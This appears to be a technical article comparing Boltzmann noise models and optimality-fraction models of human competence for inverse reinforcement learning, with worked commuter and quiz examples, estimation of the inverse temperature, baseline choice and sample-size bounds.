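# Estimating human competence: Boltzmann noise models and optimality-fraction models

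## The two models and the task used to compare them

Boltzmann noise models and optimality-fraction models both describe how well a person pursues a goal. Researchers need such a description to infer what people want from what they do. In machine learning, inferring a utility or reward function from someone's actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists ask much the same question about consumers, and biologists about animals. A Boltzmann model treats departures from the best action as random noise, whose size depends on a parameter called the temperature. An optimality-fraction model assumes only that the person's behaviour achieves a stated share of the available utility, without describing the mistakes.

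Suppose a commuter boards the slow direct train every evening although a faster route exists. She may like to read undisturbed, which is easiest on the direct train, or she may want to be home early and have misjudged the routes. Both explanations fit every evening on record, so an observer trying to infer her goals can choose between them only by assuming something about how good she is at getting what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption that links behaviour to goals a "behavioural model". They argue that inference cannot start without one, and that any tractable one will be somewhat wrong about real people.

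Assuming perfect competence doesn't settle what a person wants either. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a utility function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Still, an assumption about competence rules out some possibilities. Without one, the commuter may be arbitrarily bad at pursuing her ends, so her choice of train is compatible with her wanting anything at all.

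### The terms, on a journey home

The commuter is the *demonstrator*, the person whose goal or competence the observer wants to infer. At the station she chooses between the direct train, which takes 50 minutes, and a fast train with a change. If she takes the fast train, she then chooses between two platforms at the interchange. The whole trip home takes 40 minutes if she picks the right platform and 70 if she picks the wrong one. If she takes the direct train, she then chooses between the front and rear carriages, which makes no difference. Either way she makes two decisions, so the *horizon* T is 2.

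A *utility function* assigns a number to each course of events, with higher numbers for those the demonstrator prefers. Suppose she cares only about time and loses one unit for every ten minutes. The direct train is then worth −5, and the fast train is worth −4 or −7. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *attainable utility* V* is the expected utility of the best policy, which is −4 here. The *action value* Q* is the expected utility of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. At the station, Q* is −4 for the fast train and −5 for the direct one.

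Now suppose she always takes the fast train and finds the right platform nine times in ten. Her expected utility is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−7) = −4.3. Her *regret*, the attainable utility minus her policy's expected utility, is 0.3, or three minutes an evening.

### The Boltzmann model

In its action-level version, the Boltzmann model gives the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in situation s as

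P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to her. The parameter β is the *inverse temperature*, and it measures competence. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit, the best action takes all the probability. Only differences in value matter: an action worth d more than another is exp(βd) times as likely.

With β = 1, the commuter boards the fast train on 73% of evenings and, once at the interchange, finds the right platform 95% of the time. The wrong train delays her by ten minutes and the wrong platform by thirty, so she picks the wrong train more often. The core of the Boltzmann assumption is that worse errors are less frequent. The value of β depends on the unit of utility, which here is ten minutes. If utility were measured in single minutes, the same behaviour would correspond to β = 0.1.

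Papers differ in their notation for β. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the same parameter, Skalse and Abate call β itself the temperature, and Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that some authors use the reciprocal. Anyone comparing papers has to check whether a larger value means more skill or more noise.

Q* also assumes that the person will act optimally from the next step on, so the modelled commuter chooses a train without allowing for her own later mistakes. The fast train gets −4, the value of a journey with no mistake at the interchange, even though she goes to the wrong platform about one time in twenty under the same model with the same β.

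The path-level version applies the exponential rule once, to whole paths, so the probability of a path is proportional to exp(β × its total utility). Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Under the path-level rule, each route gets a third of the traffic. Under the action-level rule, half the drivers take the separate route at the first fork and the rest split evenly between the other two at the next, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25% of the traffic because of where the roads fork. In GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the path-level model's most likely routes matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model, a small but statistically significant difference.

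Chance makes trouble for the path-level rule. The commuter can choose a train, but she can't choose an evening on which it runs on time, and Ghosal and colleagues object for this reason to treating a demonstration as a choice among complete paths. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already offered a repair. Their maximum causal entropy model lets each action depend only on what the person has seen so far. It keeps the exponential form and replaces Q* with "soft" values:

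Q_soft(s, a) = immediate utility + expected V_soft of the next situation

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

Replacing the second line with an ordinary maximum gives Q*. V_soft equals the expected utility of the person's own noisy policy plus a bonus for randomness, so the model no longer assumes that the person will act flawlessly later. When actions have certain outcomes, this model matches the path-level one.

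At β = 1, the change lowers the fast train's share of the commuter's evenings from 73% to 59%, because a bad second choice does harm on the fast train but not on the direct one. Skalse and Abate defend the causal model with a similar pair of routes, arguing that a person of limited ability may well prefer the line with no connections to miss. But the forecast reflects more than caution, because soft values depend on the number of options as well as their quality. If the direct train offers no choice of carriage, the fast train's share rises to 74%. The forecast therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the choices. The model spread nonetheless, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at that time.

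The noise need not reflect incompetence. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) describe how economists arrive at the same exponential rule with soft values. Each action carries a random extra utility that the person sees and the analyst does not. The person chooses perfectly given these extras, and if the extras follow a Gumbel distribution, averaging over them yields the Boltzmann formula. So a low β may mean that a commuter is careless, or that they choose carefully for reasons missing from the data, such as rain or a friend on the other train.

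The choice rule goes back to 1959, when the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight and that a person picks it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Writing the weights as exponentials of utility gives the Boltzmann form. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey applied noisy choice to game theory with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds imperfectly to the others' imperfect play. Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed optimal demonstrators, but in 2007 Ramachandran and Amir published the action-level noise model as part of a Bayesian method, and in 2008 Ziebart and colleagues derived the path-level model from the principle of maximum entropy.

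### The optimality-fraction model

Write V(π) for the expected utility of the demonstrator's policy π, and b for a *baseline*, the utility level that counts as zero competence. The optimality-fraction model, as defined here, assumes that

(V(π) − b) / (V* − b) ≥ α,

with V* greater than b. At α = 1 only optimal policies qualify. At α = 0 anything no worse than the baseline does.

The share of the possible gain that a policy achieves depends heavily on the baseline, so a share means very little without one. If the commuter chose at random at every step, her expected utility would be −5.25. Her actual policy is worth −4.3, so it achieves 0.95/1.25 = 76% of the possible gain over random choice. Measured from the worst possible journey, −7, the same policy achieves 90%. Always taking the direct train scores 20% against the random baseline and 67% against the worst journey.

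Most published models related to this one bound the absolute shortfall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one and describes each imperfect demonstrator only by a known upper limit on its performance gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that every demonstrator is at most some ε short of the best, and its method returns the set of reward functions compatible with that assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning. It requires their total regret over T steps to stay below a function f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so their average regret per step approaches zero.

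Requiring a share α is equivalent to setting an absolute bound on regret, since the inequality above means that regret is at most (1 − α)(V* − b). Unlike the absolute bound, the share does not depend on the scale of utility, so the commuter's share is 76% whether the journey is counted in minutes or in tens of minutes. However, using a share requires justifying a baseline.

The optimality-fraction model has precedents in economics. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people satisfice, meaning they take an option that clears some threshold of acceptability and stop looking for the best. In Roy Radner's 1980 model of oligopoly, each firm settles for any strategy whose payoff is within ε of what its best reply to the others would earn. Radner's condition is closer to the optimality-fraction model, because Simon's chooser can set a threshold without knowing the optimum, whereas an observer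 who uses a fraction of V* has to know or estimate V*. The Boltzmann and optimality-fraction families are more closely related than this history suggests, because *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) derives the Boltzmann rule from a satisficing threshold.

The two models nevertheless constrain the commuter's behavior very differently. With α = 0.7 and random choice as the baseline, the optimality-fraction model allows any policy worth at least −4.375. She could take the direct train three evenings in eight and never err at the interchange, or she could never take the direct train and walk to the wrong platform one evening in eight. The action-level Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 also reaches 70%, but that model fixes how often she takes each action. She takes the direct train on 27% of evenings and walks to the wrong platform on 5% of her visits to the interchange.

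The weight of a single observation therefore depends on the model. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the right platform is twenty times as likely as the wrong one, so one evening on the wrong platform is real evidence that β is lower or that she wants something other than an early arrival. Under the optimality-fraction model, we learn little from that evening, because many permitted policies include one like it and the model gives no probabilities for ranking them.

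### The example task

A simpler task than the journey home allows an exact comparison of the models. The demonstrator makes T choices in a row, each between a right and a wrong answer. In the *additive* task, each right choice earns a reward of 1. In the *all-or-nothing* task, the same choices earn a total reward of 1 if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. For example, a true-or-false quiz is additive if each correct answer earns a point, and all-or-nothing if the only prize is for a perfect paper.

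| | Additive | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility V* | T | 1 |
| Expected utility of random choice | T/2 | 2⁻ᵀ |
| Expected utility if each choice is right with probability p | pT | pᵀ |
| Share of attainable utility, random choice as baseline | 2p − 1 | (pᵀ − 2⁻ᵀ) / (1 − 2⁻ᵀ) |

A person who gets each of ten questions right with probability 0.9 expects 9 points out of 10 in the additive task, which is a share of 80%. In the all-or-nothing task, the same person wins the prize 35% of the time, and the share is also 35%. The share falls because the two tasks reward correct answers differently, even though the person's skill on each question is the same.

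In the additive task, the right answer is worth 1 more than the wrong one at every step, so the action-level Boltzmann model gives the probability of choosing the right answer as p = exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)). An accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to β = ln 9, about 2.2. The path-level version gives the same p.

In the all-or-nothing task, the difference in action value is also 1 as long as every previous answer is correct. The first wrong answer leads to a *trap*, a state from which most of the attainable utility (here all of it) can't be recovered. Both answers to each remaining question are then worth 0, so under the action-level model the demonstrator picks between them at random with equal probability. Under the path-level rule, the perfect run is one of 2ᵀ paths and has probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 2ᵀ − 1). With two questions and β = ln 9, this probability is 75%, compared with 81% under the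 action-level rule.

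## Estimating the temperature when the goal is known

When the observer knows what the demonstrator wants, the only unknown in the Boltzmann model is the inverse temperature β. Assuming a known goal is most realistic when the observer sets it. For example, a teacher who announces that each correct answer earns a point knows the students' utility function, provided they care about points.

### Fitting β to a record of choices

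The observer starts by fixing the utility function and its unit. The next step is to compute the action value Q* of every option in every situation the demonstrator faced, including the options she passed up. For a record of n choices, the log-likelihood is then

ℓ(β) = Σ [ β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ) − log Σ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, b)) ],

where the outer sum runs over the choices and the inner sum over every option b open at choice i. The estimate, β̂, is the value of β that makes ℓ largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition it satisfies:

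Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ Σ P(b | sᵢ) Q*(sᵢ, b), with the probabilities P taken at β = β̂.

The left side is the total value of the actions the demonstrator took. The right side is the total the model predicts for someone with inverse temperature β̂ in the same situations. The observer raises β if she did better than predicted and lowers it if she did worse.

The second derivative of ℓ is the negative of the summed variance of the action values under the model. It is never positive, so ℓ has at most one peak and a simple search finds it. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed variance. A choice between equally good options has no variance, so the commuter's choice between the front and rear carriages of the direct train carries no information about her β.

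Suppose a student answers 100 questions in the additive task and gets 90 right. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, the student's total is 90, and the model predicts a total of 100p, where p = exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)). Setting the two equal gives p = 0.9 and β̂ = ln 9, about 2.20. Each answer has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the total has variance 9, and the standard error of β̂ is 1/√9, about 0.33. The usual 95% interval for β runs from 1.54 to 2.85, which corresponds to an accuracy between 82% and 95%. An alternative interval contains every β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, and runs from 1.59 to 2.92. It extends further above the estimate than below it because accuracy changes little once β is high, so the data are weaker evidence against high values than against low ones. Both intervals assume that the student neither improves nor tires during the quiz.

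If the model uses soft values instead of Q*, the action values depend on β, so the observer has to recompute them for each β it tries. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, derive the matching condition for this case. When β maximizes the likelihood, the demonstrator's average total reward per episode equals the expected total reward per episode under the model's policy.

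The condition for β̂ involves only a total, so quite different records can yield the same estimate. Suppose a quiz has 50 one-point questions and 50 three-point questions. One student misses only twelve one-point questions, and another misses only four three-point questions. Both lose 12 points, so both get β̂ ≈ 1.41. The model then predicts about ten errors on the one-point questions and fewer than one on the three-point questions. This describes the first student fairly well but the second badly, since all her errors are on three-point questions. An observer should therefore compare predicted and actual errors at different stakes before relying on β̂. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that noise alone can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

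### Units, extra options and perfect records

If each right answer counts for 2 instead of 1 and the student still gets 90 out of 100, the estimate of β halves to 1.10 and its standard error to 0.17. If the teacher has merely changed the unit, the estimate should change this way, as with the commuter's minutes. But if the prize has really doubled, the model with β fixed at 2.20 predicts that the student's accuracy will rise from 90% to 98.8%. If accuracy stays at 90%, the β estimated at the old stakes doesn't carry over to the new ones.

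The estimate also depends on the number of options. If each question has a second wrong answer, also worth 0, p becomes exp(β) / (exp(β) + 2). For a student who is still right 90% of the time, β̂ rises to ln 18, about 2.89. The increase is reasonable if the extra answer is plausible, since avoiding two plausible errors takes more skill than avoiding one. But β̂ also rises if a printing mistake has repeated the first wrong answer, even though the student has shown no more skill than before.

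If the student gets all 100 questions right, there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the log-likelihood keeps rising with β. The record does support a lower bound, because someone with β = 3.5 would get 100 in a row only about 5% of the time, which makes much lower values implausible. A finite estimate requires a prior. Under an exponential prior with mean 1, the most probable β after a perfect record is ln 99, about 4.6, and under one with mean 10 it is ln 999, about 6.9. For the student with ten errors, the same two priors give 2.09 and 2.19, so the choice between them hardly matters.

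A student who gets 40 out of 100 has β̂ = −0.41. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worse option, which suggests a misunderstanding or a mistake about the goal more than noise. If the analyst restricts β to nonnegative values, the estimate is 0, which hides this warning sign.

### Calibration on a known reward

According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work on learning rewards often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. They propose estimating β in a calibration phase instead. The observer tells the person which reward function to pursue, collects feedback, and picks the β that makes this feedback most likely. The observer then uses that β to interpret feedback about a reward function that only the person knows.

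The first test used simulated people in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. The reward function assigned a value to each of four colours, and every reward function had the same overall size, so β was measured in the same units throughout. Calibration used four random reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or emergency stops, in which the person halts a robot partway along its path. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average.

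Ghosal and colleagues then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback, using the fitted β, the default β = 1, or the true β. They measured normalised regret, the share of the possible gain over random behaviour that a robot loses by optimising the inferred reward. The fitted β did about as well as the true one and clearly beat the default when the simulated people were very noisy.

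Real people also make systematic errors, so the next simulations added biases. Some simulated people undervalued the future, some attended mainly to the most intense rewards, and some overrated the chance of good outcomes. For a person with both of the first two biases, normalised regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with the fitted one. An exact model of the biases lowered it to 0.05, but the standard errors were about 0.1, so 0.05 and 0.11 are hard to tell apart. Fitting β did not improve the results for optimists. Their best-fitting β varied considerably between reward functions, so a value fitted to one goal was a poor guide to another. Extremely short-sighted people had a stable β that fit their behaviour well, but this didn't guarantee success, because many reward functions explained that behaviour about equally well.

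The human study had seven participants, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they did nothing. The comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the other four and tested it on that one, which gave 35 trials across the seven participants. Fitting β worked better than using the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

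The clearest gain (p = 0.0001) came when the algorithm could also choose which kind of feedback to request. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so a skilled person's demonstration reveals a lot. A very noisy person reveals more by choosing between two well-selected paths. An algorithm with the wrong β therefore requests the wrong kind of feedback and also misinterprets the feedback it gets. The 35 trials came from seven people and are not independent, so these p-values are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear.

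Calibration also depends on people being able to adopt an assigned goal, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in some settings. A β measured under time pressure in a grid game may not describe how well the same person pursues her own goals. Even in this study, comparisons and demonstrations from the same people on the same grid required different values of β.

### The cost of a wrong β

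Suppose a person has one of two goals. Either option A is worth 1 to her and option B is worth 0, or the reverse. Her true β is ln 9, so she picks the option she prefers 90% of the time, and each choice should multiply the observer's odds on the goal it favors by 9. An observer who assumes β = 5 multiplies them by 148 instead, and after one choice is almost certain of a conclusion that is wrong one time in ten. Assuming β = 1 mostly slows the observer down. Each choice then multiplies the odds by only 2.7, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about six choices on average instead of about four.

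Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations, where overestimating β raised regret much more than underestimating it. With short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default method closer to the fitted one, and raising it to 5 made the default method worse. They also prove that when a person's choice falls short of the best one by d, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−βd). For d = 1, this bound is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5.

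Another of their propositions holds that if the person never errs, the true reward function has maximum likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. The proof is mistaken because it compares only the numerators of the Boltzmann formula, and the denominator also depends on the reward function. Suppose the true reward function gives A, B and C the values 1, 0.9 and 0, and a rival gives them 1, 0 and 0. At β = 1, a choice of A has probability 0.44 under the true function and 0.58 under the rival, so if the person always picks A, the rival has the higher likelihood. A is the best choice under both functions, so the mistake matters if the observer needs the reward values themselves, but not if the observer only wants to know what to do. Similarly, in the simulations, a β that was too low left regret almost unchanged but increased the error in the inferred reward values.

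*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns a probability distribution over optimal action values and infers the rewards from it. In the main experiments, the method received the same β that had generated the demonstrations. To test the effect of a wrong β, a separate grid-world experiment used four values, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and tried each as the assumed value for each kind of demonstrator. The experiment covered 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, with 30 random seeds, and compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

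When data were few, the learner did best with an assumed β below the true one. Slight underestimation also did better than overestimation in general, although the accuracy of the assumed value mattered more as demonstrations increased. This is probably because a low β keeps one or two possibly mistaken actions from outweighing the prior. The result supports the asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues found but doesn't quite replicate it, because probability on the best action is a different measure from regret. Bajgar and colleagues leave estimating β from the demonstrations themselves to future work.

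### Near-identical options

The repeated wrong answer in the quiz is an example of a problem that Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Under Luce's choice rule, adding a copy of an option takes probability away from all the others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows how this affects the path-level Boltzmann model. If one route passes to the left of an obstacle and an equally good one passes to the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right route lowers the left route's probability to 0.25. A robot arm has a continuum of possible paths, many of them almost identical, so there is no natural way to count them.

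Their remedy divides each path's exponential weight by its total similarity to all the available paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(utility of path) / Σ similarity(path, other path),

where the sum includes the path itself. Similarity falls off with the distance between two paths' features, such as how close each comes to an obstacle. A bandwidth parameter controls how fast it falls, and the method picks the bandwidth that best describes the density of a sample of paths. Exact copies share a single option's weight. In the quiz with the repeated wrong answer, each copy gets half the weight and β̂ returns from ln 18 to ln 9.

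To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more routes on the right. Given the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, and the similarity-weighted model predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the similarity-weighted one. However, the second group had only 37 members, too few to show that the additional routes had no effect.

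The same flaw distorts inference about goals. The Boltzmann model gives too little weight to a demonstration with many near-copies, because the near-copies enlarge the denominator, and too much weight to one in a sparse region. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and Bobu and colleagues inferred each person's preferences several times, using a different random sample of alternative paths each time. On the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the similarity-weighted model gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 paths, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. When the analysis pooled all twelve people, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The experiment could measure only consistency, because nobody knew the participants' exact preferences.

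With this remedy, the analyst judges which differences between options matter by choosing the features, instead of relying on an arbitrary count. This is still an improvement when many options are near-copies of each other. When the options are few and distinct, the ordinary Boltzmann model needs no correction.

### A separate β for each person or situation

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a derivation in which β stands for effort. A person starts out indifferent between her options and can spend a limited amount of energy, set by β, finding out which is best. If so, β should differ between people and between situations. Letting it vary requires more data, because each additional β has to be estimated from its own record of choices.

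When the goal is known and everyone shares it, the estimate of each person's β depends only on that person's choices. A hundred answers from one student at 90% accuracy give a standard error of 0.33. If ten such students give ten answers each, the standard error for each student is about 1.05, and on average more than a third of them will answer every question correctly, which makes their estimated β infinite. A prior fitted to the whole group makes the individual estimates finite and steadier, but it also pulls the estimates for unusually good and unusually bad students towards the average.

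Beliaev and Pedarsani fit a separate β to each demonstrator in a harder setting, where the observer must also learn the reward. The model assumes each person pursues a shared reward plus a personal deviation from it, so it can separate noisy choices from mistaken aims. Demonstrators with a higher β get more weight in the estimate of the shared reward. In grid-world simulations with five demonstrators and 40 paths from each, the method produced policies that were 30.3% better on average than those from standard maximum entropy methods, which treat all the data as coming from one expert. On two Atari games, with a mixture of human play and recordings from a trained program, it beat a comparable method without the personal parameters by 17%. All the methods did poorly on the human recordings alone, because the recordings didn't match the simulator.

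Besides a longer record, the extra freedom requires data that identify who produced each demonstration. The best-fitting solution isn't unique, because changing β can have the same effect as rescaling the reward. Without a penalty on the personal deviations, the method could also set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behavior with a private reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee that their method recovers the reward better than the standard approach, and in their comparisons they score the learned policies, not the accuracy of the β estimates.

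A person's β may also depend on the situation, including the length of the task. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), a weighted sum of features of the situation. When the reward is unknown, fitting this function requires labeled demonstrations from several people who share a goal, because one person's data isn't enough to separate the weights for competence from the weights for reward. The evidence is thin so far. Lerner recovered known parameters from simulated agents that followed the model, but did not run most of the planned experiments.

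When the reward is known, one person's record can in principle show that their competence differs between topics, but the record has to be long. Suppose the student's 100 questions cover two topics equally, and she gets 48 of 50 right in one and 42 of 50 in the other. The separate estimates are 3.18 and 1.66, with standard errors of 0.72 and 0.39. The single estimate from all 100 questions, 2.20, describes neither topic well, but the separate estimates differ by only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for concluding that her competence differs.

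## Estimating the share of attainable utility a person reaches

An observer can estimate the optimality fraction without modelling the person's errors. If the goal is known, the observer chooses a baseline b, computes or bounds the optimal value V*, and estimates the person's expected value V(π) from their record. The estimated fraction is (V(π) − b) / (V* − b), and an interval for V(π) gives an interval for the fraction.

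For the student who got 90 of 100 one-point questions right, V* is 100 and the estimate of V(π) is 90, so her share measured from zero points is 0.90. Random guessing earns 50 points on average, so her share measured from there is 40/50, or 0.80. If the teacher adds 100 points to every total, the share measured from zero rises to 190/200, or 0.95. If the teacher subtracts 80 points instead, it falls to 10/20, or 0.50. Neither change affects the student's ability or her reasons for answering correctly.

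Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change anyone's preferences, so zero has no special meaning. The baseline must be the utility of a specified behaviour, because that utility shifts by the same constant. Random guessing has a utility of 150 after the teacher's gift and −30 after the deduction, and the share measured from that baseline stays at 0.80.

Operations researchers run into the same difficulty in inverse optimisation, which infers the objective behind observed decisions. One of their measures of fit is the relative optimality gap, which *Inverse Optimization* (2015) defines as the difference between the obtained and optimal objective values, divided by the size of the optimal one. If the objective is a benefit, the gap is 1 minus the share measured from zero. The commuter from the first example averages 43 minutes on a journey that could take 40, which is a gap of 7.5%.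 If the clock starts at her office door, 20 minutes earlier, the gap is 5%. *Gap-gradient methods for solving generalized mixed integer inverse optimization* (2024) adds that the corresponding ratio is well defined only when the objective values are positive.

### Choosing the baseline

In video games, a score of zero can be far from zero competence. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists standard reference scores for 26 Atari games. In Crazy Climber, random play scores 10,780.5 points and a professional human player scores 35,829.4, so random play reaches 30% of the human score when measured from zero. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the professional scores 14.6, so a player who scores 0 is already 59% of the way from random play to the professional.

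Researchers therefore usually subtract the random score. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exactly the optimality fraction, with random play as the baseline and a published optimal score as V*. A share of 0 then means the person does no better than someone who ignores the goal, and a negative share means she does worse. The weakness of this baseline is that the random score depends on which options are listed. If a printing mistake repeats the wrong answer to every question, guessing earns only 33 points and the student's share rises from 0.80 to 0.85, just as the same misprint inflated β̂.

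A random agent's score can serve as the baseline of a scale but not as its unit. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tried dividing scores by the absolute value of the random agent's average score. In Freeway, where random play earns close to nothing, this turned scores of 10 to 20 into thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent's normalized score exceeded 1.

Measuring from the worst possible policy keeps the share between 0 and 1, and repeating an option doesn't change it. But one unlikely disaster can make everyone look competent. If the commuter could also fall asleep and get home after 200 minutes, her share would rise from 90% to 98%, even if she never did. The worst-case baseline also gives too much credit to people who choose at random, who would score 58% on the original journey.

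Inaction is the natural baseline for measuring what a person's efforts add. In the quiz, it means handing in a blank paper, which scores 0, so the student's share is 0.90. If each wrong answer loses a point, her total is 80 out of 100. A blank paper and random guessing then both score 0 on average, so her share is 0.80 with either baseline. Some tasks have no sensible version of doing nothing. For example, a commuter who stays on the platform never gets home. In other tasks, doing nothing is almost optimal. If an investor's default fund returns 5%, the best fund returns 5.2% and hers returns 4.8%, her share is −1, which looks disastrous even though her return is only 0.4 percentage points below the best.

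For judging skill, random choice is usually the best of these baselines, provided the options are distinct.

### Attainable and obtained utility

In the quiz, V* is obvious. When a task has several steps and the observer knows the odds, the observer can find V* by working backwards from the last decision and taking the best option at each point. If that is too much work, bounds on V* still give bounds on the share. Random choice is often easy to simulate even when the best policy is hard to find. Suppose the observer knows that random choice takes the commuter 52.5 minutes on average but can't work out the best route. The speed limit rules out any journey under 35 minutes, so the commuter's share is at least 54%. A colleague on the same trip averages 41 minutes, so the share is at most 83%. The true share is 76%.

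Atari researchers often use a human score in place of V*. A human score is only a lower bound on what is attainable, so using it overstates the share reached by anyone who beats the baseline. It also allows values above 1, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) treats as evidence of superhuman ability. For some long tasks, nobody has a useful upper bound on V*.

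The simplest estimate of V(π) is the average utility of the person's complete runs. The alternative is to add up the losses from her individual choices, using the identity

V* − V(π) = E[ Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where the sum runs over the steps of a run and V*(s) is the value of the best action in situation s. Each term is the amount by which one choice lowers the utility still attainable. Luck also raises and lowers it along the way, but these changes average out to zero. At the end of the run, the only utility still "attainable" is what the person actually got, so the losses must add up to her regret. The commuter loses nothing at the station and 3 units at the interchange one evening in ten, which gives a regret of 0.3, as before.

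Counting losses removes luck from the estimate. Suppose random delays, unrelated to her choices, add a standard deviation of ten minutes to the commuter's journey. After 100 evenings, the standard error of her share is 0.11 if the observer averages journey times and 0.07 if the observer averages losses. However, averaging losses requires Q* for every situation she reaches, whereas averaging complete runs requires only their totals. She must also have reached those situations through her own choices, because testing her only at the interchange would not show how often she boards the wrong train.

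### How many runs it takes

If b and V* are known exactly, the observer can convert an interval for V(π) into one for the share by subtracting b from both ends and dividing by V* − b. The student's accuracy has a standard error of 0.03, so the usual 95% interval runs from 84% to 96%. With random guessing as the baseline, the interval for her share runs from 0.68 to 0.92. It is twice as wide because guessing earns half the points, which makes V* − b equal to 0.5.

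This interval relies on a normal approximation, which can fail badly in small samples. After a perfect record, for instance, it has no width at all. Hoeffding's inequality, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states in full, avoids the approximation. For n independent runs with utilities between 0 and 1, it gives

P(|average − V(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40) / (2ε²). With ε = 0.05, that is 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so at least 738 runs are needed.

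The ±0.05 applies to utility, and the error in the share is larger by a factor of 1 / (V* − b). If the best policy is worth 1 and random choice 0.5, estimating the share to within ±0.05 requires estimating utility to within ±0.025, which takes 2,952 runs.

What counts as a run depends on the task. In the all-or-nothing quiz, only a whole paper has a payoff, so 738 runs means 738 papers. In the additive quiz, each answer counts as a run if the answers are independent, and eight papers of 100 questions are enough to estimate accuracy to within ±0.05. If the student tires towards the end of a paper, or one mistake leads to another, the observer can safely treat only whole papers as independent.

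The figure of 738 is cautious. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that Hoeffding's interval amounts to assuming a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. A person who earns 1 nine times in ten and otherwise 0 has a variance of 0.09, for which the normal approximation gives only about 139 runs. In *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025) give formulas that also use the variance but, unlike the normal approximation, hold for any sample size. If the observer already knows that the variance is 0.09, the formula requires 313 runs. If the observer has to estimate it from the same runs, the number is about 660, only slightly below 738. The saving is larger for people whose results vary less. For example, with an estimated variance of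 0.01, about 310 runs are enough.

All of these guarantees require known limits on utility. Jain and colleagues cite a theorem by Bahadur and Savage which implies that no interval is both valid and useful if the possible outcomes are unrestricted. For example, a driver who causes a catastrophe once in a thousand trips has a 48% chance of completing 738 trips without one. If the catastrophe could be arbitrarily bad, her clean record puts no lower limit on her expected utility.

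### Afriat's index

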